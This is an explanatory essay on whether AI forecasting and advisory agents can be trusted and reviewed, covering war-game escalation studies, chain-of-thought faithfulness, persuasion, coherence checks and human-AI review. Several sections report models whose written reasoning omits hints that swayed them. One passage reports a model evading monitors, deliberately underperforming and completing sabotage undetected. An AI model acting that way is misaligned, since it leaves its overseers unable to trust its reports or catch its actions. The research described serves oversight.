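International crises have most of these difficulties because they are rare, opponents react, and no one can replay them. Researchers have therefore put language models in simulated crises.

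*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the risk of escalation. It tested five models in simulations where eight nations, all controlled by the same model, chose actions over a series of turns, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date.

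More recent results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing.

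But these models were acting as leaders, and a model that plays a ruthless leader in a game may still give cautious advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested recommendations more directly by giving seven models 400 scenarios. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

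A simulation can reveal that a model's advice changes with details that shouldn't matter, or that the model overlooks a whole class of options. This is useful because a commander would want to know before a crisis that an agent never proposes backing down. But a simulation can't show how often such flaws would appear in real use, because the designers choose the actions and rules, the model may treat the exercise as fiction, and mistakes have no real consequences. These three studies also include no human leader who can reject the advice. For the same reasons, a simulation that found no such flaws would be weak evidence of safety. A simulation also can't show that the recommended action was right unless its rules capture how real governments behave, which is usually what people disagree about.

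At a June 2026 panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what follows (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

### What makes a scenario useful?

Planners can't score a scenario like a forecast, because it has no probability attached, and assigning one afterwards doesn't help much. A scenario with five independent details, each 70% likely, has only a 17% chance of getting them all right, and adding another detail would lower that chance further. If judges instead scored scenarios on how closely they resembled what happened, vague ones would score best.

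Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation. Military planners do this when they prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. This advice suggests a test for an agent that has drafted thirty scenarios for the manufacturer: remove each one in turn and see whether any plan looks better or worse. If twenty of the thirty are versions of an export ban that defeat the same plans, the firm has far fewer useful scenarios than it thinks. A scenario in which the second supplier depends on the same port as the first might be more useful than all twenty, even if it never happens.

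This test measures whether a scenario changes a plan, but the change could be for the worse. Kayyem judges disaster management by the harm it avoids, for instance 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. Measuring that in a real disaster requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. An exercise makes this easier. The ministry could give AI-drafted scenarios to half of its regional offices, chosen at random, and let the others plan as usual. A few months later, it could run the same surprise shortage exercise in every office, written by people who hadn't seen the scenarios, and compare how long each office keeps its patients supplied.

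## Can an explanation show whether a recommendation deserves trust?

An experiment with regional offices takes months, but a minister who must approve or reject the medicine reserve this week has only the agent's recommendation and any explanation that comes with it. "Explanation" can mean several things, and an agent can supply one without the others.

| What the agent supplies | Question it answers for a minister or board | Example |
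|---|---|---|
| Sources | Where does this claim come from? | A link to the regulator's inspection report |
| Rationale | What is the case for this forecast? | A page arguing that contaminated plants often stop production |
| Visible reasoning | What did the model write on the way to its answer? | Long working notes, including ideas it dropped |
| Factors that moved the forecast | Which evidence made the difference? | Without the inspection report, the forecast falls from 35% to 12% |
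| What would change it | What should we watch for? | If the plant passes a new inspection, the forecast falls to 15% |

Robert de Neufville argues in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that decision-makers don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome unless they also know why it is likely and what would make it more or less likely. He works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts and gains if customers want more than a number, but he is right about this. Suppose the ministry learns that there is a 35% chance of a stoppage. A second plant in the same country would help if the main danger is contamination but not if it is an export ban, so the ministry can't choose a remedy without knowing the reasons behind the forecast.

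### Reasons for the answer and causes of the answer

A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation usually describes why the answer is correct, which may differ from how the model produced it.

Suppose an agent's rationale discusses the inspection report at length, but its forecast is high mainly because someone typed "the minister is worried about this plant" into the prompt. Everything in the rationale may be true, and the ministry may learn something about the plant from it, but a reviewer who checks every stated reason still hasn't checked the forecast. An agent can also faithfully report that it relied on a news story that is false.

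### Do models mention the hints they use?

Researchers can't easily observe what caused an answer, so they often introduce a cause and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the feature.

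In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long working notes before answering. According to Young's summary, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. When a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length isn't a reliable sign of openness.

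Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models that anyone can download. He asked each one 498 questions with no hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so 79% of the time when the hint was an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorisation, 54% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and only 36% when it was a claim about what the model itself had answered earlier. The last two types are the most relevant to the ministry, because its staff could easily mention the minister's opinion or last month's forecast in a prompt.

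These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader and the model may have changed in the meantime. The results of his two scoring methods also differed. For the hint that stated the professor's opinion, a method that starts by looking for key phrases produced a score of 97%, compared with 54% from an AI judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The ministry can learn little from a vendor's claim that its agent's reasoning is 90% faithful unless it knows which test produced the figure.

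A rougher count of key phrases suggests that models acknowledge the hints in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a board that receives only the final rationale will miss influences it could have found in the notes.

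*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three fairly small models, challenges these studies by arguing that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments on one side, and those arguments might then settle the answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. That is a good reason not to call every omission a lie, but the minister would still want to know that her own opinion had affected the forecast.

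### Reasoning about the future

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that forecasts are harder to check than multiple-choice answers because there is no correct line of reasoning to compare them with. The paper also examines models that forecast past events while simulating ignorance of the outcomes. Their forecasts differed from those that real ignorance would produce. The gap was largest for reasoning models, even though their written reasoning showed the fewest signs of knowledge of the outcomes.

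Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small model trained specifically for forecasting. They gave it a question with several news articles, then removed one article and asked again. In 23% of the cases where the missing article had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't. When the researchers inserted articles they had made up, the model's reasoning failed to show their influence only 2.9% of the time.

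The researchers also had a larger version of the model answer before writing any reasoning. Its answer and confidence were mostly the same as when it reasoned first, and reasoning made it only slightly more accurate. This suggests that an AI forecaster's notes may often be closer to a defence of its first impression than to a record of how it reached a view. But both models are much smaller than the best commercial ones, and some of the researchers work for Eternis, which makes both models.

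Sarfati and colleagues had more success with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. The probes predicted which way a forecast would move in 84% of cases, including some where the written reasoning gave no sign of the change. The ministry couldn't use this method on most commercial agents, because it requires access to the model's internals.

The reasoning of the most advanced models may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage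 tasks undetected.

OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. These findings don't directly concern forecasting, but a ministry that plans to supervise its agent by reading the agent's reasoning should expect a newer model to forecast better and possibly be harder to supervise this way.

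### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help much if readers can't use it to tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people working with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which fits automation bias.

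Kim and colleagues found similar results with language models. They asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw an answer from a fictional AI system, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
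|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People who saw neither agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. At those rates, explanations increase the total number of correct decisions as long as the AI is right more than about 30% of the time (4.6/15.6). An organisation could therefore see its average accuracy improve after adding explanations, even though its staff got worse at catching mistakes. The harm from a single disastrous mistake they miss could outweigh that improvement.

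Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which the ministry can't take for granted.

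Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. People accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but only 70% when it contradicted itself. For example, the explanation for the Brazil question gave population figures that implied about half. A better writer than this AI system would have removed the contradiction but might have left the answer wrong, so more polished explanations could make errors harder to spot.

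Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

On logic questions from a law school admission test, explanations were much more useful. The researchers chose questions so that the AI got 60% right. People who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while people who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5%. The second group also agreed with more of its right answers and scored 72.5% overall, better than the AI alone. Each group had 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the groups' overall scores is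 too large to be plausibly due to chance.

A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, while a forecast's rationale contains only part of what they need. The minister's staff can check the arithmetic and whether the agent answered their question, but they can't tell from the rationale whether inspectors found contamination or whether the agent overlooked a second report. A rationale should therefore help them catch errors of logic much more than errors of fact or omission. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved forecasts or officials.

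### Quality, length and persuasion

A well-argued rationale is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 rationales from a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament for sixty reasoning patterns, such as using base rates or relying on gut feeling. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with forecast accuracy, so it accounts for about 3.6% of the variation. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

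On the data that people and the language model both rated, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. People gave much higher ratings to longer rationales, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. In a second dataset, however, human ratings of single forecasts predicted accuracy about as well as the model's.

People wrote all these rationales. Working out a base rate usually takes a person some effort, and the score may partly reflect that effort. An agent can easily write a paragraph about base rates for any forecast, so the same paragraph is probably weaker evidence when an agent writes it.

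An explanation may also be more convincing than it should be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British volunteers' minds about government policy. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters who had been paid to prepare. In another experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

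The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across the 13 groups in the comparison, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The evidence is limited, because there were only 13 group averages and the restriction changed the speed and length of the messages as well as the number of claims. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought they had been lied to.

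These volunteers were forming opinions rather than reviewing forecasts, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them, so an agent that writes a neutral report may have a smaller effect. Most of the effect on opinions also faded within five to ten months, but a minister may sign a contract the same afternoon she reads the recommendation. If an agent supports that recommendation with 40 claims instead of 12, she will probably find it more convincing, but her confidence is almost no evidence that the claims are true.

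### Tracing claims and changing inputs

The ministry can also test the agent without relying on what it writes about itself. The simplest test is to trace its claims to their sources. A reviewer opens the cited page, checks whether it supports the claim, and looks for the original report behind any news story.

Checking every source takes too long, as the forecast with 212 sources showed, but checking a sample can reveal general carelessness. If one source in ten is bad, a random sample of 20 will include at least one bad source about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A sample is much less likely to catch a single decisive error. If one false story among the 212 sources changed the forecast, a sample of 20 has only a 9% chance of including it. Tracing the agent's sources also can't reveal a document that the agent never found.

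Staff can find out which sources matter most by changing one input and running the agent again. If removing the inspection report lowers the forecast from 35% to 12%, they know to read that report closely. If the report is decisive according to the rationale but removing it hardly changes the forecast, the rationale may not reflect how the agent produced the forecast.

A forecast may also stay the same because other documents repeat the information that was removed. If three newspapers carried the inspection report's main finding, removing the report still leaves the agent with three copies of that finding. Staff therefore need to remove everything about an event at once. They should also keep the other documents fixed, because an agent that searches again may find different evidence.

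A small change in a forecast may be random. If forecasts on identical evidence vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a fall from 35% to 28% could easily be chance. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2 points. At $8 a run, all twenty would cost $160, which is trivial for a decision about $2 million.

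Staff can also add a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a sentence saying that the minister doubts there will be a stoppage, and see whether the forecast drops. This tests for influences that models' explanations often omit, and it works even if the written reasoning is worthless. It can't show whether the agent weighs relevant evidence correctly.

### Repeating the run and testing coherence

Researchers can rerun an agent to see how much its forecast varies. If they have access to the model's full reasoning, they can also restart the reasoning from different points and compare the answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes using this method to find where a hint takes effect. Even if all the runs agree, they may still share a mistake.

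In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's return on various shares, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Yet many of the answers were incoherent, meaning that they couldn't all be right under the laws of probability. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two combined. The combined figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the other two.

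The ministry can run a similar check with three questions. Suppose the agent gives a 50% chance that the plant will fail its next inspection, and a 60% chance of a stoppage if it does. The chance of both must then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the agent gives 40% when asked for the chance of both, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

A trader could make money from this error without knowing anything about medicine. Suppose the agent accepts bets at its own probabilities. The trader makes three bets:

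- She sells the agent a bet that pays €1 if both events happen, and receives 40 cents.
- She pays 60 cents for a bet that pays €1 if a stoppage follows a failed inspection, with her money back if the plant passes.
- She pays 30 cents for a bet that pays 60 cents if the plant fails.

She has spent 50 cents overall. If the plant fails and stops production, she collects €1.60 and owes €1, which leaves her with 60 cents. If it fails and keeps going, she collects 60 cents. If it passes, she gets her 60 cents back. She therefore makes 10 cents whatever happens. A guaranteed profit like this is known as a Dutch book, and Andrews and Sarkar use it to measure how incoherent a model is.

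*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. None of the checks requires waiting for the outcome, so the ministry could apply them now to a forecast for 2040.

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar compared, rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But when Paleka and colleagues used 2024 models to build a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, it improved only on the checks they had built it to pass, and its forecasts were no more accurate. If a vendor trains its agent to pass the ministry's checks, passing them will therefore stop being good evidence of accuracy.

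The coherence of an agent's answers also depends on how the ministry asks its questions. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant note, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". When Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 related questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. Staff should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions when they are testing an agent, but they should probably ask them all at once when they need numbers they can use together.

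A failed check also doesn't show which number is wrong. The 40% could be correct if the chance of a failed inspection were 67%, or if the chance of a stoppage after a failure were 80%. A forecaster can pass every check and still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone whose forecasts are coherent but who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

Staff can test the recommendation itself in much the same way. They can tell the agent in one run that a stoppage would cost $10 million and in another that it would cost $4 million. At a 35% risk, this change should reverse its advice on the reserve. If it recommends buying both times, its advice doesn't follow from the costs in its rationale.

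## Does human review make the forecasts better?

Staff who have traced an agent's sources and rerun it with different inputs may decide that its forecast is wrong and change it. Whether the new forecast is more accurate depends on how good their judgement is and whether they make the same mistakes as the agent. Before an organisation lets reviewers change forecasts, it needs to know whether their changes make the agent's forecasts more accurate. Experiments often show that people forecast better with AI than without it, but that comparison doesn't show whether people improve on the AI's forecasts.

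### A tournament of thirty ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared managers, investors and language models at predicting which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Everyone made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, when almost all the campaigns were still running, so nobody could look up the answer. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before they knew the results.

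All the forecasters worked from the same anonymous project summaries, each about 500 words long, which left out the money raised so far. Each of 19 models compared all 435 pairs of the 30 projects twice, once in each order in case it favoured whichever project came first, making 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

The researchers also recruited 346 American managers online, had each of them make three comparisons, and merged the answers into one ranking. Three investors, all current students or recent graduates of an MBA programme, ranked the 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without using AI or search engines.

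The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and averages 0 if the forecaster guesses at random. The last column of the table shows the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks divided by the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
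| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' merged ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

(The paper's introduction gives the best person only 60% of pairs, but 67% fits the rank correlation better.)

The managers did badly on the first two measures and very well on the third. This can happen because two projects raised $482,000 and $429,000, together 78% of the top five's money. A forecaster who left either project out of the top five picks lost about 40 points. One such miss is enough to explain why the best investor did worse than the managers.

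The gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.063). The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the best of 19 models had more chances to do well by luck than the best of three investors. The evidence for Gemini's lead over the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001), but the managers were a weak benchmark. They earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, none of them saw more than six projects, and each pair got between two and three human judgements on average.

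Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise on 26 other projects, this time with models only. Gemini's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63, while GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting scored 0.69. The second set was harder, because nearly a third of the projects raised less than $100, but Gemini's first score was probably also partly luck. The models that did well the first time mostly did well again.

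### Adding the rankings together

To test whether people and models did better together, the researchers put everyone's scores on a common scale after the predictions were in and added them with equal weight. Gemini and the best investor together scored 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74 alone. No other pairing of a person and a model beat its stronger member either. The only pair that beat Gemini was two models, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.77, and that small gain could easily be chance.

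Csaszar and colleagues conclude that organisations face an "augmentation trap", in which a human final check makes a better model's forecasts worse. But their experiment didn't test a final check, because it combined investors' and models' rankings with equal weight. No investor saw a model's ranking, asked for the reasons behind it, or chose which judgements to overrule. Equal weighting moved the whole ranking halfway towards the investor's, whereas a real reviewer would leave most of an agent's forecasts alone. The researchers say that working together during the forecast might give different results.

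The comparison with Gemini also depends on hindsight, because nobody knew before the campaigns closed that Gemini would win. The Claude models score well on most standard tests but ranked near the bottom of the models here. An organisation that had chosen a Claude model might have gained from a good investor's opinion.

### When a second opinion helps

Some arithmetic shows why a combination can be worse than its better half. Suppose the manufacturer's agent and an analyst each forecast how many weeks a delivery will take. Neither is too high or too low on average. The agent's errors have a standard deviation of 1 week and the analyst's 1.5 weeks, so their error variances, which are the squares, are 1 and 2.25. If the firm takes the simple average of the two forecasts, its error variance is

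(1² + 1.5² + 2 × r × 1 × 1.5) / 4

where r is the correlation between their errors. If the analyst's mistakes have nothing to do with the agent's, r is 0 and the error variance is 0.81. The firm does better than by using the agent alone, even though the analyst is the worse forecaster, because their mistakes partly cancel out. If r is 0.5, the two are often wrong in the same direction and the variance rises to 1.19. The firm would then do better to ignore the analyst.

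It could also use the analyst's input but give it less weight. The table shows the ideal weight at several correlations. The agent's forecast alone has a variance of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Variance with equal weights | Best weight for the analyst | Variance with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 14% | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 0% | 1.00 |

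Moving the agent's forecast towards the analyst's helps only if the correlation between their errors is below the agent's typical error divided by the analyst's, which here is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Above that limit, the formula gives the analyst a negative weight. In theory the firm should then move away from her view, but it will never know the correlation precisely enough to do so. The limit falls as agents improve. If the agent's typical error shrank to half a week and the analyst's stayed at 1.5 weeks, the limit would be 0.33.

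The same reasoning applies roughly to the Kickstarter rankings. The best investor's ranking could improve Gemini's only if the correlation between the two was below 0.45/0.74, or about 0.61. The combined score of 0.67 implies that it was about 0.58, so even with ideal weights, adding the investor's ranking would have raised Gemini's score by less than 0.01. With only 30 projects this estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the main problem was how little useful information the investor's ranking added to Gemini's, rather than the equal weighting.

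Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Csaszar and colleagues use a standard formula in which n forecasts with a correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten runs of one model with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 independent forecasts. By the same formula, five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent reviewers. Reviewers' errors may well be this correlated if they have all read the agent's rationale first.

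These figures assume that neither forecaster has a consistent bias. Suppose instead that the agent's forecasts are a week too short on average. Its mean squared error is then 2, and averaging with an unbiased, independent analyst cuts it to 1.06. The firm could do slightly better without her if it has kept a record of the agent's forecasts, because it could then add a week to each one and cut the error to 1.

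### Is crowdfunding a fair test of strategy?

Csaszar and colleagues use "strategic foresight" to mean accurate judgement about uncertain business outcomes, which is narrower than what governments mean by the term. The Kickstarter task is narrower still, since forecasters had to predict which of several products the public would pay for within a few weeks. This resembles a venture fund's work of sorting through hundreds of proposals, and the researchers reasonably recommend AI for a first pass in such cases.

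Forecasting fundraising is much less like deciding whether to add a second supplier. No competitor or government reacted to the forecasts, the forecasters had no influence on the result, and nobody had to estimate what an action would change. Fundraising is also an incomplete measure even of a venture's success, since a project can raise $480,000 and never deliver a working product.

GPT-5 wrote all the summaries from the campaign pages, in a standard format. This made the comparison fair in that everyone had the same facts, but it kept people from gathering their own, as an investor normally can by telephoning the founder, handling the prototype or asking a former colleague about the team. The tournament therefore shows that good models were better than these people at judging a short text, but not whether a reviewer with her own sources would have improved the forecasts.

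### Does AI help people, or do people help AI?

Earlier research seemed to favour combining human and AI judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and each could consult an AI assistant. Some had an assistant instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters, while others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities. Both of the stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

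Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped. One question with extreme answers heavily affected the results. When it was excluded, the good assistant's advantage was 41% and the bad one's was 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude it after seeing the data, so the difference between the assistants is less certain than the benefit of having either.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. An earlier study had found that GPT-4 alone did not reliably beat a forecaster with no information, so people had plenty to add to such a model. More importantly, the main comparison was between people using different assistants, so it shows that those assistants helped people but not whether people improved on the assistants' own forecasts.

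*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments from many fields that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives identifying fake reviews as an example of a task where people did worse than the AI and made the results worse when they had the final say. AI alone was 73% accurate on that task.

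In these experiments, combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024). If this holds for foresight, people and agents should gain more from drafting scenarios together than from agreeing on a probability. That is a guess, because few of the experiments resembled foresight work and all used older AI systems.

Newer experiments on business strategy are no more encouraging about accuracy. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, studied 348 people and found no improvement in foresight among those who used a language model. These participants considered more factors but in less depth, and felt more overloaded with information.

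Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, had 976 managers develop a plan for a start-up that would cut restaurant food waste, then revise it. Roughly a third had no AI help, a third could chat with GPT-4o, and a third used a system of three specialised agents that guided them through a theory of why the business would work. Experts who didn't know which group a plan came from rated its quality from 1 to 5.

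GPT-4o improved the revised plans by about a quarter of a point compared with no help. The agent system had no detectable effect on average quality, but its users raised their estimate of their own plan's chances by 3.3 percentage points more than people without AI did. People with PhDs who used the agents raised it by 8.4 points more, also without producing better plans. Managers with at least ten years' experience did write better plans with the agents. According to the paper's summary, they did so without inflated confidence. Their confidence did rise, but the improvement in their plans may have justified it. These subgroup results are exploratory and need to be replicated.

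This experiment shows that using an agent can make people more certain without improving their work, so a director who asks a reviewer "How sure are you?" may get a misleading answer. The experiment can't show who predicted best, because none of the plans became a real business.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Human reviewers can miss an agent's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It affects experts as well as novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with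 wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Someone reviewing a forecast of a drug shortage sees only part of the evidence, whereas a radiologist has the scan to look at. An AI's explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing.

In the food-waste experiment, managers who used GPT-4o reported a stronger tendency to rely on AI afterwards, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with those who had no AI. The increase among users of the agent system was half as large. People who reported a stronger tendency to rely on AI at the start improved their plans slightly more, although this link was weak. Following good advice is sensible, so to diagnose automation bias an organisation has to look at what reviewers do when the agent is wrong, not just how often they agree with it.

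The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to use a machine's forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) asked people to predict how well business students would do, then let them bet on either their own predictions or a statistical model's. People who had seen how the model performed were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. They seemed to forgive their own errors more easily than the model's.

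Managers may stop listening to an agent after its first public failure. If it gives a 20% chance of a stoppage and the stoppage happens, they may lose trust in it, although a single outcome is weak evidence against a forecast. According to Camuffo and colleagues, later experiments by Dietvorst and his co-authors found that letting people adjust an algorithm's advice even slightly made them much less averse to it. A ministry could let its reviewers move a forecast by up to five percentage points, which would limit the damage from bad corrections and might keep staff from abandoning the agent.

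Anchoring is subtler, because it affects reviewers who are trying to think for themselves. People who have seen a number tend to stay close to it, even when it is irrelevant. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

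An agent's forecast is much better evidence than the random number from a wheel in an anchoring experiment, so a reviewer is often right to move towards it. But her agreement may then look like independent confirmation. Suppose she would have said 15% on her own. She reads the agent's 35% first, moves halfway towards it and reports 25%. The minister sees two forecasts ten points apart, although the independent forecasts would have differed by twenty. If the reviewer writes down her number before she opens the agent's report, the minister sees the full disagreement and can ask what caused it.

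Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether consulting the same assistant makes people's forecasts so alike that averaging them no longer helps. Their data didn't consistently show this, but the test covered only six questions, and people may rely more heavily on today's agents.

### What happens to the reviewers' own skill?

Review can add information only while the reviewers can still forecast. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) studied Turkish secondary-school students, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more of the practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

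Unlike those students, who were failing to learn a skill, experienced forecasters could lose one they already have. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

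Forecasters may be more vulnerable than doctors to losing their skills because they get so little feedback. A reviewer who only approves an agent's forecasts never makes her own, so nobody can score her and she can't learn from her mistakes. In the delivery example, if the analyst's typical error grows from 1.5 to 2 weeks through lack of practice, the highest correlation between her errors and the agent's at which she can help falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Her errors will probably also become more like the agent's if she gets most of her information from it. The firm could slow this decline by having its analysts make some forecasts without the agent and scoring them.

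### Superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment argues that superforecasters and AI together will produce the best forecasts. According to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many forecasters think AI struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment expects people to keep a role there because "machines are backward looking by definition".

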